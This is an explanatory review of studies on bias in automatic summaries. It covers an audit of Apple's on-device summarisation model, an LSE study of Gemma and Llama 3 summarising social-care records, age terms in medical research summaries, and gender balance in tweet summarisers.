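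The framework gives access to "the same on-device model that powers Apple Intelligence", according to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*. But Apple also says it has fine-tuned its models for particular jobs, including summarising notifications. The audit therefore tested the model underneath the feature, and the summaries on a lock screen could be more or less biased than those in the audit. AppleInsider thinks the results are close to what people would see in other companies' messaging apps.

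Press accounts say the researchers analysed more than 10,000 summaries, but one of their four tests used over 70,000 texts. If each of those texts was summarised once, the four tests would have produced at least 79,000 summaries. The press figure may leave out the large test. The other three would total 10,900 summaries if the researchers summarised each news headline ten times, as they did with their invented news stories.

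### Which ethnicities the summaries kept

For the first test, the researchers used 200 invented news stories that stated the main character's ethnicity. Each story had four versions, in which the character was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The model summarised every version ten times, which gave 8,000 summaries, or 2,000 for each group.

| Ethnicity in the story | Summaries that kept it | Summaries that dropped it |
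|---|---|---|
| White | 53% | 47% |
| Black | 64% | 36% |
| Hispanic | 86% | 14% |
| Asian | 89% | 11% |

The model dropped "white" more than four times as often as "Asian". Dropping the word doesn't make a summary false, so this is representation bias without hallucination.

The differences are too large to attribute to chance. The smallest gap from the White versions is 11 points, for Black characters. That gap is more than twice its standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance, even if the ten summaries of each version count as one observation.

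The Decoder describes whiteness as an "invisible default", the idea of markedness from the previous section. That explains why "white" comes last in the table, but not why the rate for Black characters is closer to the rate for White characters than to the rates for Hispanic and Asian characters. Perhaps the model treats "Hispanic" and "Asian" more like nationalities, which news summaries often mention, but this test can't show whether it does.

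The test doesn't support AppleInsider's stronger claim that the model assumes people are white, because every story stated the character's ethnicity and the model never had to guess it. When a summary leaves out the ethnicity, it is the reader who may assume the person is white.

### First names in headlines

The researchers also had the model summarise 200 real BBC headlines. It kept women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69%, and more often referred to men by surname alone. According to The Decoder, research links surname-only references to higher perceived status.

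Neither HELM's word lists, which contain no names, nor Steen and Markert's inclusion score, which matches people by last name, would register this difference.

This result is less secure than the one for ethnicity. Unless the researchers swapped the names, the men and women in the headlines were different people, and a summariser may shorten the names of the best-known people. If the men were more often presidents and prime ministers, fame could explain some of the gap. With only 100 men and 100 women, a gap of 11 points could also be due to chance.

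### Ambiguous pronouns

The largest test used more than 70,000 short texts, each with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. An example in the same style would be:

> The architect phoned the secretary because she was running late.

Either of them could be late, so a faithful summary would keep the ambiguity or leave out who was late. "Secretary running late" would be a hallucination.

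Each text mentioned two people and included a pronoun that could refer to either. Apple's model tied the pronoun to one of them in 77% of summaries. In 67% of those cases, the link followed a gender stereotype, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon. AppleInsider wrongly describes the test as if the texts gave no gender and the model made the doctor a man.

These percentages measure two separate faults. The 77% shows how often the model settled a question that the text left open, and the 67% shows how often stereotypes matched its answer. Multiplying them gives the share of all texts that ended in a stereotyped invention:

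0.77 × 0.67 = 0.52, or 52%

Another 25% of the texts ended in an invention that went against the stereotype, and the remaining 23% kept the ambiguity.

A model that picked a person at random for just as many pronouns would follow the stereotype in half of the 77%, or 38.5% of all texts. Apple's model exceeded this by about 13 percentage points. So most of its stereotyped inventions would have occurred even without a preference for stereotypes, because it guessed so often. The comparison assumes that the texts used "he" and "she" equally for each pair of professions. If they did, a rule such as always choosing the first person mentioned would also match the stereotype half the time.

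The model's choices can also be compared with employment figures instead of a coin toss. The Decoder reports that they almost perfectly matched women's actual share of each profession in the United States. Suppose that women make up 90% of one profession and 30% of another. With no other clue, "she" is three times as likely to mean the person in the first profession. A guesser who always chose the more likely person would follow the stereotype every time and be right three times out of four.

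The 67% therefore doesn't show that the model exaggerates real differences between professions. But as with BART's guessed nationalities, the errors affect people who don't fit the pattern, such as a female architect whose lateness the summary attributes to the secretary.

### Other social groups, and a comparison with Gemma

The fourth test used 900 ambiguous scenes covering eight other social dimensions, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. They resemble the previous section's scenes about the neighbours and the coffee table, but the text does not make clear who did what.

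In one scene, the text doesn't specify which of two clients has tested positive, and Apple's model assigned the result to the gay client. In another, the text doesn't specify which of two panellists is unfamiliar with the topic, and the model chose the one with short stature. Its summaries also linked a Syrian student to terrorism and called a pregnant job applicant unfit for work.

The model invented an association of this kind in 15% of cases, and 72% of those followed a stereotype. AI Forensics ran the same scenes through Gemma3-1B, an open Google model about a third the size. It invented associations in 6% of cases, and 59% of those followed a stereotype.

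The last three columns of this table are calculated from the published rates, and show shares of all the texts in a test.

| Test and model | Ambiguity settled | Stereotyped, among those settled | Stereotyped, of all texts | Against stereotype, of all texts | Stereotyped if the model had tossed a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns: Apple | 77% | 67% | 51.6% | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| Social scenes: Apple | 15% | 72% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
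| Social scenes: Gemma3-1B | 6% | 59% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

On the social scenes, Apple's model produced about three times as many stereotyped inventions as Gemma, mostly because it guessed more often. If it had guessed in only 6% of the scenes, as Gemma did, but kept its own preference for stereotypes, its share of stereotyped inventions would have fallen from 10.8% to 4.3%. If it had still guessed in 15% of the scenes but its guesses had followed stereotypes only as often as Gemma's, the share would have been 8.9%.

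The evidence that Gemma's invented details tend to be stereotyped is weak. With one summary per scene, its 6% amounts to about 54 inventions, of which 32 were stereotyped. If stereotyped and non-stereotyped inventions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Apple's model produced about 97 stereotyped inventions out of 135, which would almost never happen by chance. Because Gemma invented so little, even the difference in the share of inventions that were stereotyped (72% for Apple's model, 59% for Gemma) could be chance, but the difference in how often the models invented details (15% and 6%) is too large to be.

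AI Forensics takes the comparison as evidence that the task doesn't make such errors inevitable. That is fair as a conclusion about how often models guess, since a smaller model did the same task with fewer inventions. But it doesn't show that Gemma is the better summariser, because a model that copies more of its source, as Pegasus did, will also keep more of the ambiguity. It also doesn't show that Gemma models in general are free of bias, since one of them described men's and women's needs differently in the care records covered in the next section.

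Apple's results varied even more between tests, from 15% on the social scenes to 77% on the pronouns. The rate of guessing evidently depends heavily on how researchers construct the texts, so neither figure is an error rate for ordinary messages.

### Rare messages and a very large number of users

AppleInsider considers the use of synthetic messages the biggest flaw in the research, since real messages may seldom contain such ambiguous pronouns. AI Forensics acknowledges this limit, calling its texts "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions, not naturalistic notifications". But AppleInsider also says that even a rare fault could occur many times across hundreds of millions of devices.

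Both points can be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 million people each receive ten summaries a day, and one message in 100,000 contains an ambiguous pronoun of the kind in the audit. Apple's model would process 10,000 such pronouns a day and, at the audit's rates, interpret about 5,200 of them according to a stereotype. But a typical user would see a stereotyped interpretation only about once every 50 years.

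The large total matters most for errors that can hurt someone even if they happen only once, such as attaching a positive test result to the wrong client. It matters less for stereotypes, which are reinforced gradually as people see the same pattern repeatedly. A better estimate of either harm would require knowing how often real messages are ambiguous, which the audit did not measure.

The objection has little force against the headline test, which used real text and did not depend on ambiguity. It applies partly to the ethnicity test. A friend's text message rarely states that someone is white, but news reports do state people's ethnicity, and Apple summarises news notifications as well as personal ones.

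### Apple's response and its newer models

Apple does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. The closest it has come is a statement about earlier errors in news summaries. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a notification that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, a murder suspect, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) describes a similar error, in which the feature shortened a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested".

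TechRadar's *Apple's AI headlines are more of a break from reality* quotes Apple calling the features a beta version and promising a clearer label for AI-written summaries. Apple then switched off summaries for news apps. It brought them back in iOS 26 with a permanent label and a choice to continue or turn them off, according to 9to5Mac. These changes did not affect summaries of personal messages, and a label does not show readers which details the model has added or dropped.

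Apple has since replaced the model twice. It announced a new on-device model with iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and another with iOS 27 in June (Apple, *Foundation Models updates*). The audit came out on February 12, before the public release of iOS 26.4, so it almost certainly tested the older model. Apple released iOS 27 to the public on September 14, according to *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026). The model changes only when someone updates their device, so people who haven't updated may still have the one that AI Forensics tested.

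The direct successor in iOS 27 is AFM 3 Core, which also has 3 billion parameters. The most capable devices can run a larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced. In Apple's own tests, human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers to its predecessor's on 45.6% of prompts and the predecessor's on 23.3%. The graders considered truthfulness, so the new model may well invent less detail. But their ratings don't measure whether it treats groups alike, and a grader who sees one summary at a time cannot notice a model dropping "white" more often than "Asian".

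In its announcement of these models, Apple says that it works to "avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases", but it gives no measurements of bias. Notebookcheck's report on iOS 27, *Apple’s new Siri was explicitly commanded to prevent AI identity and bias* (2026), covers an instruction to Siri that it has no gender or nationality of its own, which has no direct bearing on how summaries describe other people.

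European law could eventually require more. AI Forensics argues that Apple's model counts as general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act, and that it might also count as a model with "systemic risk" because of its reach, which would bring stricter duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. AI Forensics says Apple benefits from this delay. The delay would not seem to cover a model first released with iOS 27, unless it counts as a version of an older model.

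Repeating the audit on the new models should be easier than the original work. Since March 2026, Apple has offered a toolkit that lets researchers run the on-device model from Python without building an app.

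## Summaries of care records and medical studies

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), used real care records, whereas AI Forensics wrote most of the texts in its audit itself. Summaries of these records could affect how much help someone gets, while a mistake in a phone notification usually does little damage. Rickman had four models summarise social workers' notes on older people in London, with each person described once as a man and once as a woman. Google's Gemma used more direct language for men and mentioned their health problems more often than women's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference in the study's overall assessment.

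### 617 records in two versions

The notes come from one local authority's case system and date from 2010 to 2020. When social workers there assess someone, they write a "pen portrait" of the person's needs. Rickman had records on 3,046 people, and 2,030 of these records included a portrait of at least 200 words. Rickman then removed near-duplicates, portraits of more than 500 words (which exceeded the computer's memory), portraits that mentioned domestic violence, and portraits that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

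Llama 3 prepared the remaining texts. It copied each portrait with the spelling and punctuation corrected, then used that copy to write a second version with the person's gender changed, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith became an 87-year-old Mr Smith. A program compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and Rickman dropped any pair whose sentences differed in length, not counting gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men. The people were 82 years old on average.

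The summarisers were Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, both released in 2024, and two models from 2019, BART and Google's T5, as benchmarks. Each model summarised every version at six maximum lengths, from 50 tokens to no limit:

617 records × 2 genders × 6 lengths × 4 models = 29,616 summaries

That makes 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly doubles the figure to 29,616.

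### Counterfactual fairness

Rickman's standard is *counterfactual fairness*, which states the same-treatment standard in terms of probability:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every y

Here *A* is the person's gender, *X* is everything else about them, and *Ŷ* is the system's output. The arrow shows the gender given to the system, which is the person's real one, *a*, on the left and the other one, *a′*, on the right. Every possible output *y* must be equally likely whichever gender the system receives.

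Bias is easy to check when the output is a number, such as an insurance premium. Summaries are harder to compare, and the models choose their words partly at random, so Gemma could summarise one unchanged record in two different ways. A difference between one man's summary and the matching woman's summary is therefore weak evidence of bias. Rickman looked across thousands of summaries for persistent differences in tone, in how often they mentioned health and in the use of individual words.

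### Tone and health

Two programs measured tone by scoring sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). SiEBERT, trained on reviews and social media posts, gives each sentence either 0 or 1. Regard, built to detect bias against demographic groups, also gives values in between. The table shows the average score for women minus the average for men, with an asterisk where the gap is significant.

| Summariser | Regard | SiEBERT |
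|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.0069* | 0.0420* |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |
| BART | −0.0036 | 0.0094* |
| T5 | −0.0049* | −0.0100* |

Gemma's summaries were more positive about women than about men. SiEBERT classified about four more sentences in every hundred as positive. This gap is about a fifth of the standard deviation that remains after accounting for the record, model and length, while the gap measured with Regard is less than a tenth of the standard deviation.

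Gemma's gaps are small but consistent. In the working-paper version of the study, Rickman redrew the sample of records 1,000 times. Gemma's gap was significant every time on SiEBERT and 962 times on Regard. BART's and T5's gaps were significant in 331 to 651 of the samples, depending on the model and the tool, and Llama 3's were significant in 40 or fewer.

In a care record, a negative sentence often states a need, such as something the person can no longer do, so a more positive tone is not necessarily an advantage for women. To find out what explained the scores, Rickman listed words on four themes and counted them in the summaries. This table, calculated from the published counts, shows how much more often the words appeared in men's summaries than in women's.

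| Summariser | Physical health | Mental health | Physical appearance | Subjective language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +4.7%* | +8.1%* | +9.9%* | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 | −0.6% | −0.6% | −0.5% | −1.3% |
| BART | 0.0% | +6.0% | +1.5% | +5.7%* |
| T5 | +1.3% | −3.3% | −1.6% | +3.8% |

Gemma used 15,065 physical health words for men and 14,391 for women, or about 4.1 and 3.9 per summary. The difference is one extra word for men in every five or six summaries.

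Gemma's zero for subjective language hides differences that cancel out. The list includes "needs", which Gemma used 447 more times for women, so it must have used other words on the list more for men. (The paper's text says that Gemma used more subjective language for men, but its counts show no difference.)

### Gemma's wording for men and women

Rickman also tested every word separately. The frequency of 34 words differed significantly by gender in Gemma's summaries, compared with 21 in BART's, two in T5's and none in Llama 3's. These are some of Gemma's:

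| Word | Women's summaries | Men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| needs | 3,656 | 3,209 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The words "text" and "describe" are common in women's summaries because Gemma often began them by writing that the text describes Mrs Smith's care needs. For men, it more often wrote directly that Mr Smith has care needs.

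"Despite" usually introduced a statement that a woman was coping. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the record of an 84-year-old living alone, as a man and as a woman. It wrote that the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It wrote of the woman: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both statements could be true of the same person, but a manager who read only the summaries would probably send help to the man first.

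Rickman picked such pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how often the contrast was this stark. The count for "disabled", which LSE's press release highlights, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each record has six summaries per model and 18 mentions could come from as few as three records. BART showed the opposite imbalance, using the word 18 times for women and never for men. "Unable" and "complex" are better evidence because Gemma used them much more often.

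### Omission, and whom it favours

If a man's summary mentions delirium and the woman's does not, the model may have omitted it from hers or invented it in his. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms, almost 1.6 million checks in all, and found only 18 cases where a term in the summary was missing from the record, 11 for women and seven for men. The differences in diagnoses therefore come mainly from omission. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's had "subsequent health complications".

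The search covered only medical terms, so it would not catch an unsupported claim that a woman was independent. It also doesn't explain why Gemma left more out of the summaries for women. An opening about what "the text describes" may use up words and leave less room for diagnoses when the summary has to be short, but Rickman did not test this.

Women could get less help if summaries play down their illnesses, because councils allocate care according to need. The same difference might hurt men in other decisions, since a summary that dwells on what a man cannot do might make him seem less able to go on living at home. Rickman didn't have social workers make decisions from the summaries, so any effect on care is an inference. Meeting the person should correct some false impressions, though Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect this to remove the effect entirely.

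Some retellings have changed the finding. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 article, says that Gemma turned facts about women's cognitive decline and fracture risk into emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Rickman's counts don't support this. Gemma used more mental health words for men than for women, and the word "emotional" stood out in BART's summaries, not Gemma's. BART used it more for women (33 times, against six for men) but used "anxious" almost only for men (30 times, against one for women).

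### Weak points in the design

Llama 3 prepared the texts and was also the model found to be unbiased. A model might treat text in its own style more evenly than another model would, which would make Llama 3 look less biased relative to Gemma. More of the original portraits were also about women, so more of the men's versions were rewritten.

This probably doesn't explain Gemma's results, since Rickman reports that the listed health words appeared equally often in the male and female versions. Rickman also repeated the test on about 400 notes written by language models and again found differences for Gemma but not for Llama 3. Still, Llama 3's result would be more convincing if a different program had swapped the genders.

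The tone scores are harder to trust. The correlation between Regard and SiEBERT was only 0.09, and longer summaries scored as more positive on Regard but more negative on SiEBERT. Both show a gender difference in Gemma's summaries, but they evidently measure different things, and Rickman relies on the word counts to interpret the difference.

Rickman had planned to use a third tool, based on a model called DistilBERT, but first tested all three on the original portraits. The DistilBERT tool scored the male versions 0.0071 lower than the female versions, although they differed only in gender. That gap is about the size of Gemma's on Regard, so a biased tool alone could have produced such a result. Regard and SiEBERT had gaps of only 0.0006 on the same texts, and neither was significant.

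The check was valuable, but it could not cover phrases that Gemma added. SiEBERT must label every sentence positive or negative, even a neutral one about what a text describes. If it usually labels such neutral sentences positive, Gemma's tendency to use them for women would account for part of the gap.

Rickman's test of the theme counts treats each word as independent, but one summary can contain several health words, and each record has six summaries per model. The theme results are therefore probably less certain than their p-values suggest. The results for single words are more reliable because Rickman also required each word to pass a test that compared summaries of the same record.

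Llama 3 could still have a small bias. The 95% confidence interval for its gap on SiEBERT, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.014 to 0.003. That rules out a gap as large as Gemma's, but not a small one that makes women's summaries more negative. Rickman adds that even a rare difference can matter. BART's summaries described decisions as "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men. This difference is not statistically significant, but a single such remark could influence a social worker.

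The portraits are also much shorter than a full care record, which can span decades, and they come from one part of London. Rickman notes that other studies of Llama 3 have had mixed results. Shan and colleagues (2025) found Llama 3 fairer than Gemma across a range of prompts, while other work found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia text.

### AI notes in English social work

According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models. Parker, in *Transcribing trust*, names some of the products on offer, including Magic Notes from Beam, Minute from the government's i.AI team, and Microsoft's Copilot. A product's name doesn't identify the model it runs on, and a supplier can replace the model without renaming the product, so these names don't show whether any council uses the version of Gemma that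 Rickman tested.

Google said its teams would examine the findings and pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already out, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. The objection is fair, since the result can't show how later versions behave.

Most of the recent evidence comes from a study of AI transcription tools by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Parker works. The tools record a conversation and turn it into notes, so errors can enter when the software transcribes speech or summarises it. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the institute's finding that 85 local authorities use such tools for social care. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026).

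Many of the social workers welcomed the time they saved. But Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch" and warned that nobody was fully assessing the risks of bias and hallucination. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce, but the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that their views of the tools' reliability vary widely. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, argues that the benefits depend on proper review of the notes, along with regulation, testing and guidance.

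*Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a warning that social workers' use of these tools is harming the integrity of documents in family cases. Healthwatch England found that AI note-takers had got drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 such tools are in use and none is regulated as a medical device.

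Interviews and error reports can show that mistakes reach official records, but not whether those mistakes affect women more than men. Testing for that difference requires matched records like Rickman's. Rickman wants regulators to make such tests compulsory for models used in long-term care, and has published the code for running them.

The government has so far chosen guidance, and published its first on AI for both children's and adults' social care on November 20, 2026. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) describes this guidance as non-statutory. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), presents summarising case notes as one of the benefits of AI and cites a trial in Swindon in which the time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to an hour and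 a half. It also covers governance, data protection and professional oversight, but does not mention bias. The time saved is a strong reason to use these tools, but it also makes their faults matter more, because a busy social worker may not reread the full notes.

### Age in summaries of medical research

Age can matter as much as gender in a medical summary, since a treatment that is safe for adults may harm a child. *LLMs Do Not See Age* examined whether models keep information about age when they summarise research. The researchers collected 44 systematic reviews, which bring together the existing studies on a question. Each review concerned children, adults under 60, or people aged 60 and over.

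Three models received the abstracts of the studies behind each review, about 27 on average, and wrote an abstract for the review as a whole. They were GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen2.5-14B and Longformer, an older model built for long scientific documents. The researchers then compared the age terms in each model's abstract, such as "older adults" or "adults aged 18–35", with those in the published one:

- **Retention** is the share of the published abstract's age terms that the model's abstract also contains.
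- **Omission** is the share that is missing, or 1 − retention.
- **Hallucination** is the share of age terms in the model's abstract that match nothing in the published one.
- **Length penalty** is the proportion by which the model's abstract exceeds a token limit.

Two terms match if they are identical or if their embeddings are similar enough. The *Demographic Salience Score* (DSS) combines the measures. The researchers gave retention and the penalties the same weight, so after rescaling the formula comes down to:

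DSS = retention − hallucination − length penalty

A negative result counts as 0. For GPT-4.1 nano's abstracts about children, for example, the score is 0.84 − 0.12 − 0 = 0.72.

The table shows the results for a prompt that did not mention age. The last column applies the formula to the published averages.

| Age group | Model | Retention | Hallucination | Length penalty | Published DSS | Recalculated DSS |
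|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Children | Qwen | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Children | Longformer | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Adults | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Adults | Qwen | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Adults | Longformer | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Older adults | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
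| Older adults | Qwen | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Older adults | Longformer | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

All three models kept the fewest age terms in reviews about adults. The drop was largest for Longformer, which kept 45%, compared with more than 90% in reviews about other groups. Markedness may explain this, since writers may mention age less prominently when the patients are ordinary adults, which would make it easier for a model to drop.

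The study can't settle this because the age groups differ in more than age. It has no equivalent of gender-swapped pairs, since changing the patients' age in a real clinical study would make its findings false. Each group has only 14 or 15 reviews, on different medical topics. The significance tests also compare the models only within each age group, so they show that Longformer kept significantly fewer age terms for adults than the other two models did, but not whether adults fared significantly worse than children.

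"Hallucination" also has an unusual meaning here. A term counts as hallucinated if it is missing from the published review's abstract, even if it appears in the studies that the model summarised. One of the paper's examples is a mention of prisoners in a review about helping young adults to stop smoking. The model may have invented this detail, or one of the studies may have taken place in a prison. A model can also lose points for omitting an exact average age that was never in the abstracts it received.

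Qwen's scores of zero are partly due to a length penalty, without which it would score 0.39 for children and 0.04 for adults. GPT-4.1 nano may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to find the age terms in the texts, and it might recognise its own phrasing more easily. A manual check found 59 of 60 annotations correct, which makes large errors unlikely.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model which age group the studies concerned. The models then used more specific terms, such as "healthy elderly men and women", but overall retention rose in only two of the nine combinations of model and age group. GPT-4.1 nano's retention for adults fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Qwen's retention for adults rose from 0.78 to 0.93, but its hallucination score rose too, from 0.74 to 1.14 for adults and from 0.58 to 2.06 for children. These scores exceed 1, which a share can't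 do, because the published code divides by the number of age terms in the published abstract instead of the number in the model's abstract. A score of 2.06 means that Qwen added about two unmatched age terms for every age term in the published abstract.

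## Summaries of what many people wrote

Sometimes the people most affected by a summary are those who wrote the source text. A company may summarise thousands of product reviews, or a lecturer may summarise what students wrote about a class. Such a summary can describe everyone it mentions fairly and still leave out what one group of writers said. To test for this, researchers usually label each writer by gender, race or politics, then check how much of each group's writing makes it into the summary.

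### Tweets by men and women

Dash and colleagues had eight extractive summarisers each pick 50 tweets from a larger collection. One collection contains 4,037 tweets about Claritin, an allergy drug, of which women wrote 2,505 (62%) and men 1,532 (38%). The gender balance matters here because women mentioned serious side effects, such as heart palpitations, that men did not.

The researchers applied the three share-based standards from the first section. "Equal representation" would mean 25 tweets from each gender, and "proportional representation", or source shares, would mean 31 by women and 19 by men. "No adverse impact" is the 80% rule, which compares the groups' selection rates. A summariser called LexRank, for example, picked 34 tweets by women and 16 by men:

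- Women's rate: 34 ÷ 2,505 = 1.357%
- Men's rate: 16 ÷ 1,532 = 1.044%
- Lower rate ÷ higher rate: 1.044 ÷ 1.357 = 0.77

The result is below 0.8, so men suffer adverse impact. The ratios in the table are calculated from the published counts in the same way.

| Summariser | Women's tweets | Men's tweets | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Group below its source share | Group failing the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
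| ClusterRank | 33 | 17 | 0.84 | Men | None |
| DSDR | 31 | 19 | 1.00 | None | None |
| LexRank | 34 | 16 | 0.77 | Men | Men |
| LSA | 35 | 15 | 0.70 | Men | Men |
| LUHN | 34 | 16 | 0.77 | Men | Men |
| SumBasic | 27 | 23 | 0.72 | Women | Women |
| SummaRuNNer (RNN) | 33 | 17 | 0.84 | Men | None |
| SummaRuNNer (CNN) | 30 | 20 | 0.92 | Women | None |

None of the eight summaries represents the genders equally, seven don't match the gender shares in the source tweets, and four fail the 80% rule. But this is weak evidence that the summarisers are biased towards one gender. A program that drew 50 tweets at random would fail the 80% rule nearly half the time, and all eight counts are within four tweets of the expected 31.

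The direction of the bias also changed between collections. LSA picked 35 tweets by women from a collection about Claritin, but only 20 from one about the #MeToo movement, where a proportional summary would have included 28. Dash and colleagues found that the group a summariser favoured could also change with the length of the summary. Their results show that these summarisers do not guarantee balance, which is a particular problem for small groups. In a collection about the 2016 US election, 7% of the tweets were politically neutral, and three of the eight summaries included at most one neutral tweet.

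### Methods that balance the authors

Dash and colleagues built three remedies. ClasswiseSumm summarises each group's tweets separately and joins the results. ReFaSumm takes an existing summariser's ranking and moves tweets by the smaller group up until they reach a chosen share. FairSumm chooses from all the tweets together, but limits how many it may take from each group. Within those limits, it looks for the summary with the highest score:

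score = λ₁ × coverage + λ₂ × diversity

The two λs are weights. Coverage is the total similarity between the chosen tweets and all the tweets in the collection. For diversity, the program groups tweets with similar content into clusters, adds up the value of the chosen tweets in each cluster, and takes the square root of each total. A second tweet from the same cluster therefore adds about 41% as much as an equally valuable first one, which discourages repetition.

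The researchers measured quality with ROUGE, here on a scale from 0 to 1, against summaries by three human annotators. FairSumm's scores were higher with balancing than without it:

| Collection | No balancing | Equal shares | Source shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.568 |
| #MeToo | 0.569 | 0.613 | 0.648 |
| US election | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.490 |

Dash and colleagues suggest that matching the source's proportions did best because the annotators had instinctively kept opinions in roughly those proportions. ReFaSumm had mixed effects on existing summarisers. With equal shares on the #MeToo tweets, it lowered ClusterRank's score from 0.560 to 0.532 but raised LexRank's from 0.414 to 0.564.

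All three methods need a group label for each author. When the researchers deliberately gave FairSumm the wrong gender for 30% of the #MeToo authors, its summaries averaged 29 tweets by women and 21 by men, instead of the intended 25 each.

*EquiSumm* (Wanjari, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by balancing tweets by the gender they discuss, regardless of who wrote them. It uses names and a list of gendered words to sort tweets into those about men, women, both or neither, and assigns unclear tweets to the group they most resemble. It then takes the same number of tweets from each group, choosing those most similar to the rest of their group.

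A summary's score is the female share of its gendered words minus the male share, so 0 means balance. On 485 #MeToo tweets, EquiSumm scored −0.05, compared with 0.21 for LSA and 0.35 for a version of LexRank that first groups tweets by topic. HELM's score, which compares the shares with an equal split, is half of each figure, ignoring the sign, or about 0.03 for EquiSumm, 0.10 for LSA and 0.18 for the LexRank version.

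Wanjari and colleagues did not measure quality, so it is unknown whether this balance made the summaries worse. Their score also has the weaknesses of any word count, since a tweet that it counts as "female" may be hostile to women. One of their examples of such a tweet asks whether any woman from a certain background "cried victim".

### Whose summary a system matches

ROUGE scores depend on who wrote the human summaries. In *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021) asked American crowd workers to pick the three most important sentences from short Wikipedia biographies, then compared these choices with the output of MatchSum, a leading extractive summariser from 2020.

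| Authors of the human summaries | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| White men | 0.436 |
| White women | 0.418 |
| Other women | 0.371 |
| Other men | 0.347 |

MatchSum's summaries were most similar to those by white men and least similar to those by men who were not white. Similarity varied more by race than by gender. The researchers collected only about one human summary per biography, so the groups mostly summarised different texts, which may explain part of these differences.

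In a second experiment, people chose which of two summaries they preferred. Women under 30 chose TextRank, a much simpler system from 2004, slightly more often than MatchSum (48% to 45%), while older women and men of all ages preferred MatchSum. Young Black participants also preferred TextRank. If developers choose between summarisers using ratings or reference summaries from one group, they may pick a system that suits other groups less well.

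### Student reflections on science classes

Baghel, Lekshmi Narayanan and Yoder (2024), in *A Fairness Analysis of Human and AI-Generated Student Reflection Summaries*, studied summaries of students' responses to lectures. After each lecture, students in physics, engineering and computing courses at two American universities wrote about what had interested or confused them. A skewed summary could affect teaching, because a lecturer who reads only the summary may spend the next class on the problems it mentions.

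The researchers used a structural topic model to link topics to gender. The model grouped words that tend to occur together into 50 topics and represented each reflection as a mixture of them. It also estimated how much each topic's share differed between men and women after allowing for the course and the question. The differences were small, at most about two percentage points. Women wrote more about projects and presentations, and men wrote more about specific concepts such as wave frequency.

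The researchers then estimated the mixture of topics in each summary and measured its distance from the mixtures in men's and women's reflections on the same lecture. They used four distance formulas. The table shows results for one, cosine distance, where a lower number means a closer match.

| Summary | Distance from men's reflections | Distance from women's reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Human, extractive | 0.448 | 0.442 |
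| Human, abstractive | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| MatchSum, extractive | 0.453 | 0.444 |
| GPT-3.5, extractive | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| BART, abstractive | 0.551 | 0.555 |
| GPT-3.5, abstractive | 0.55 | 0.57 |

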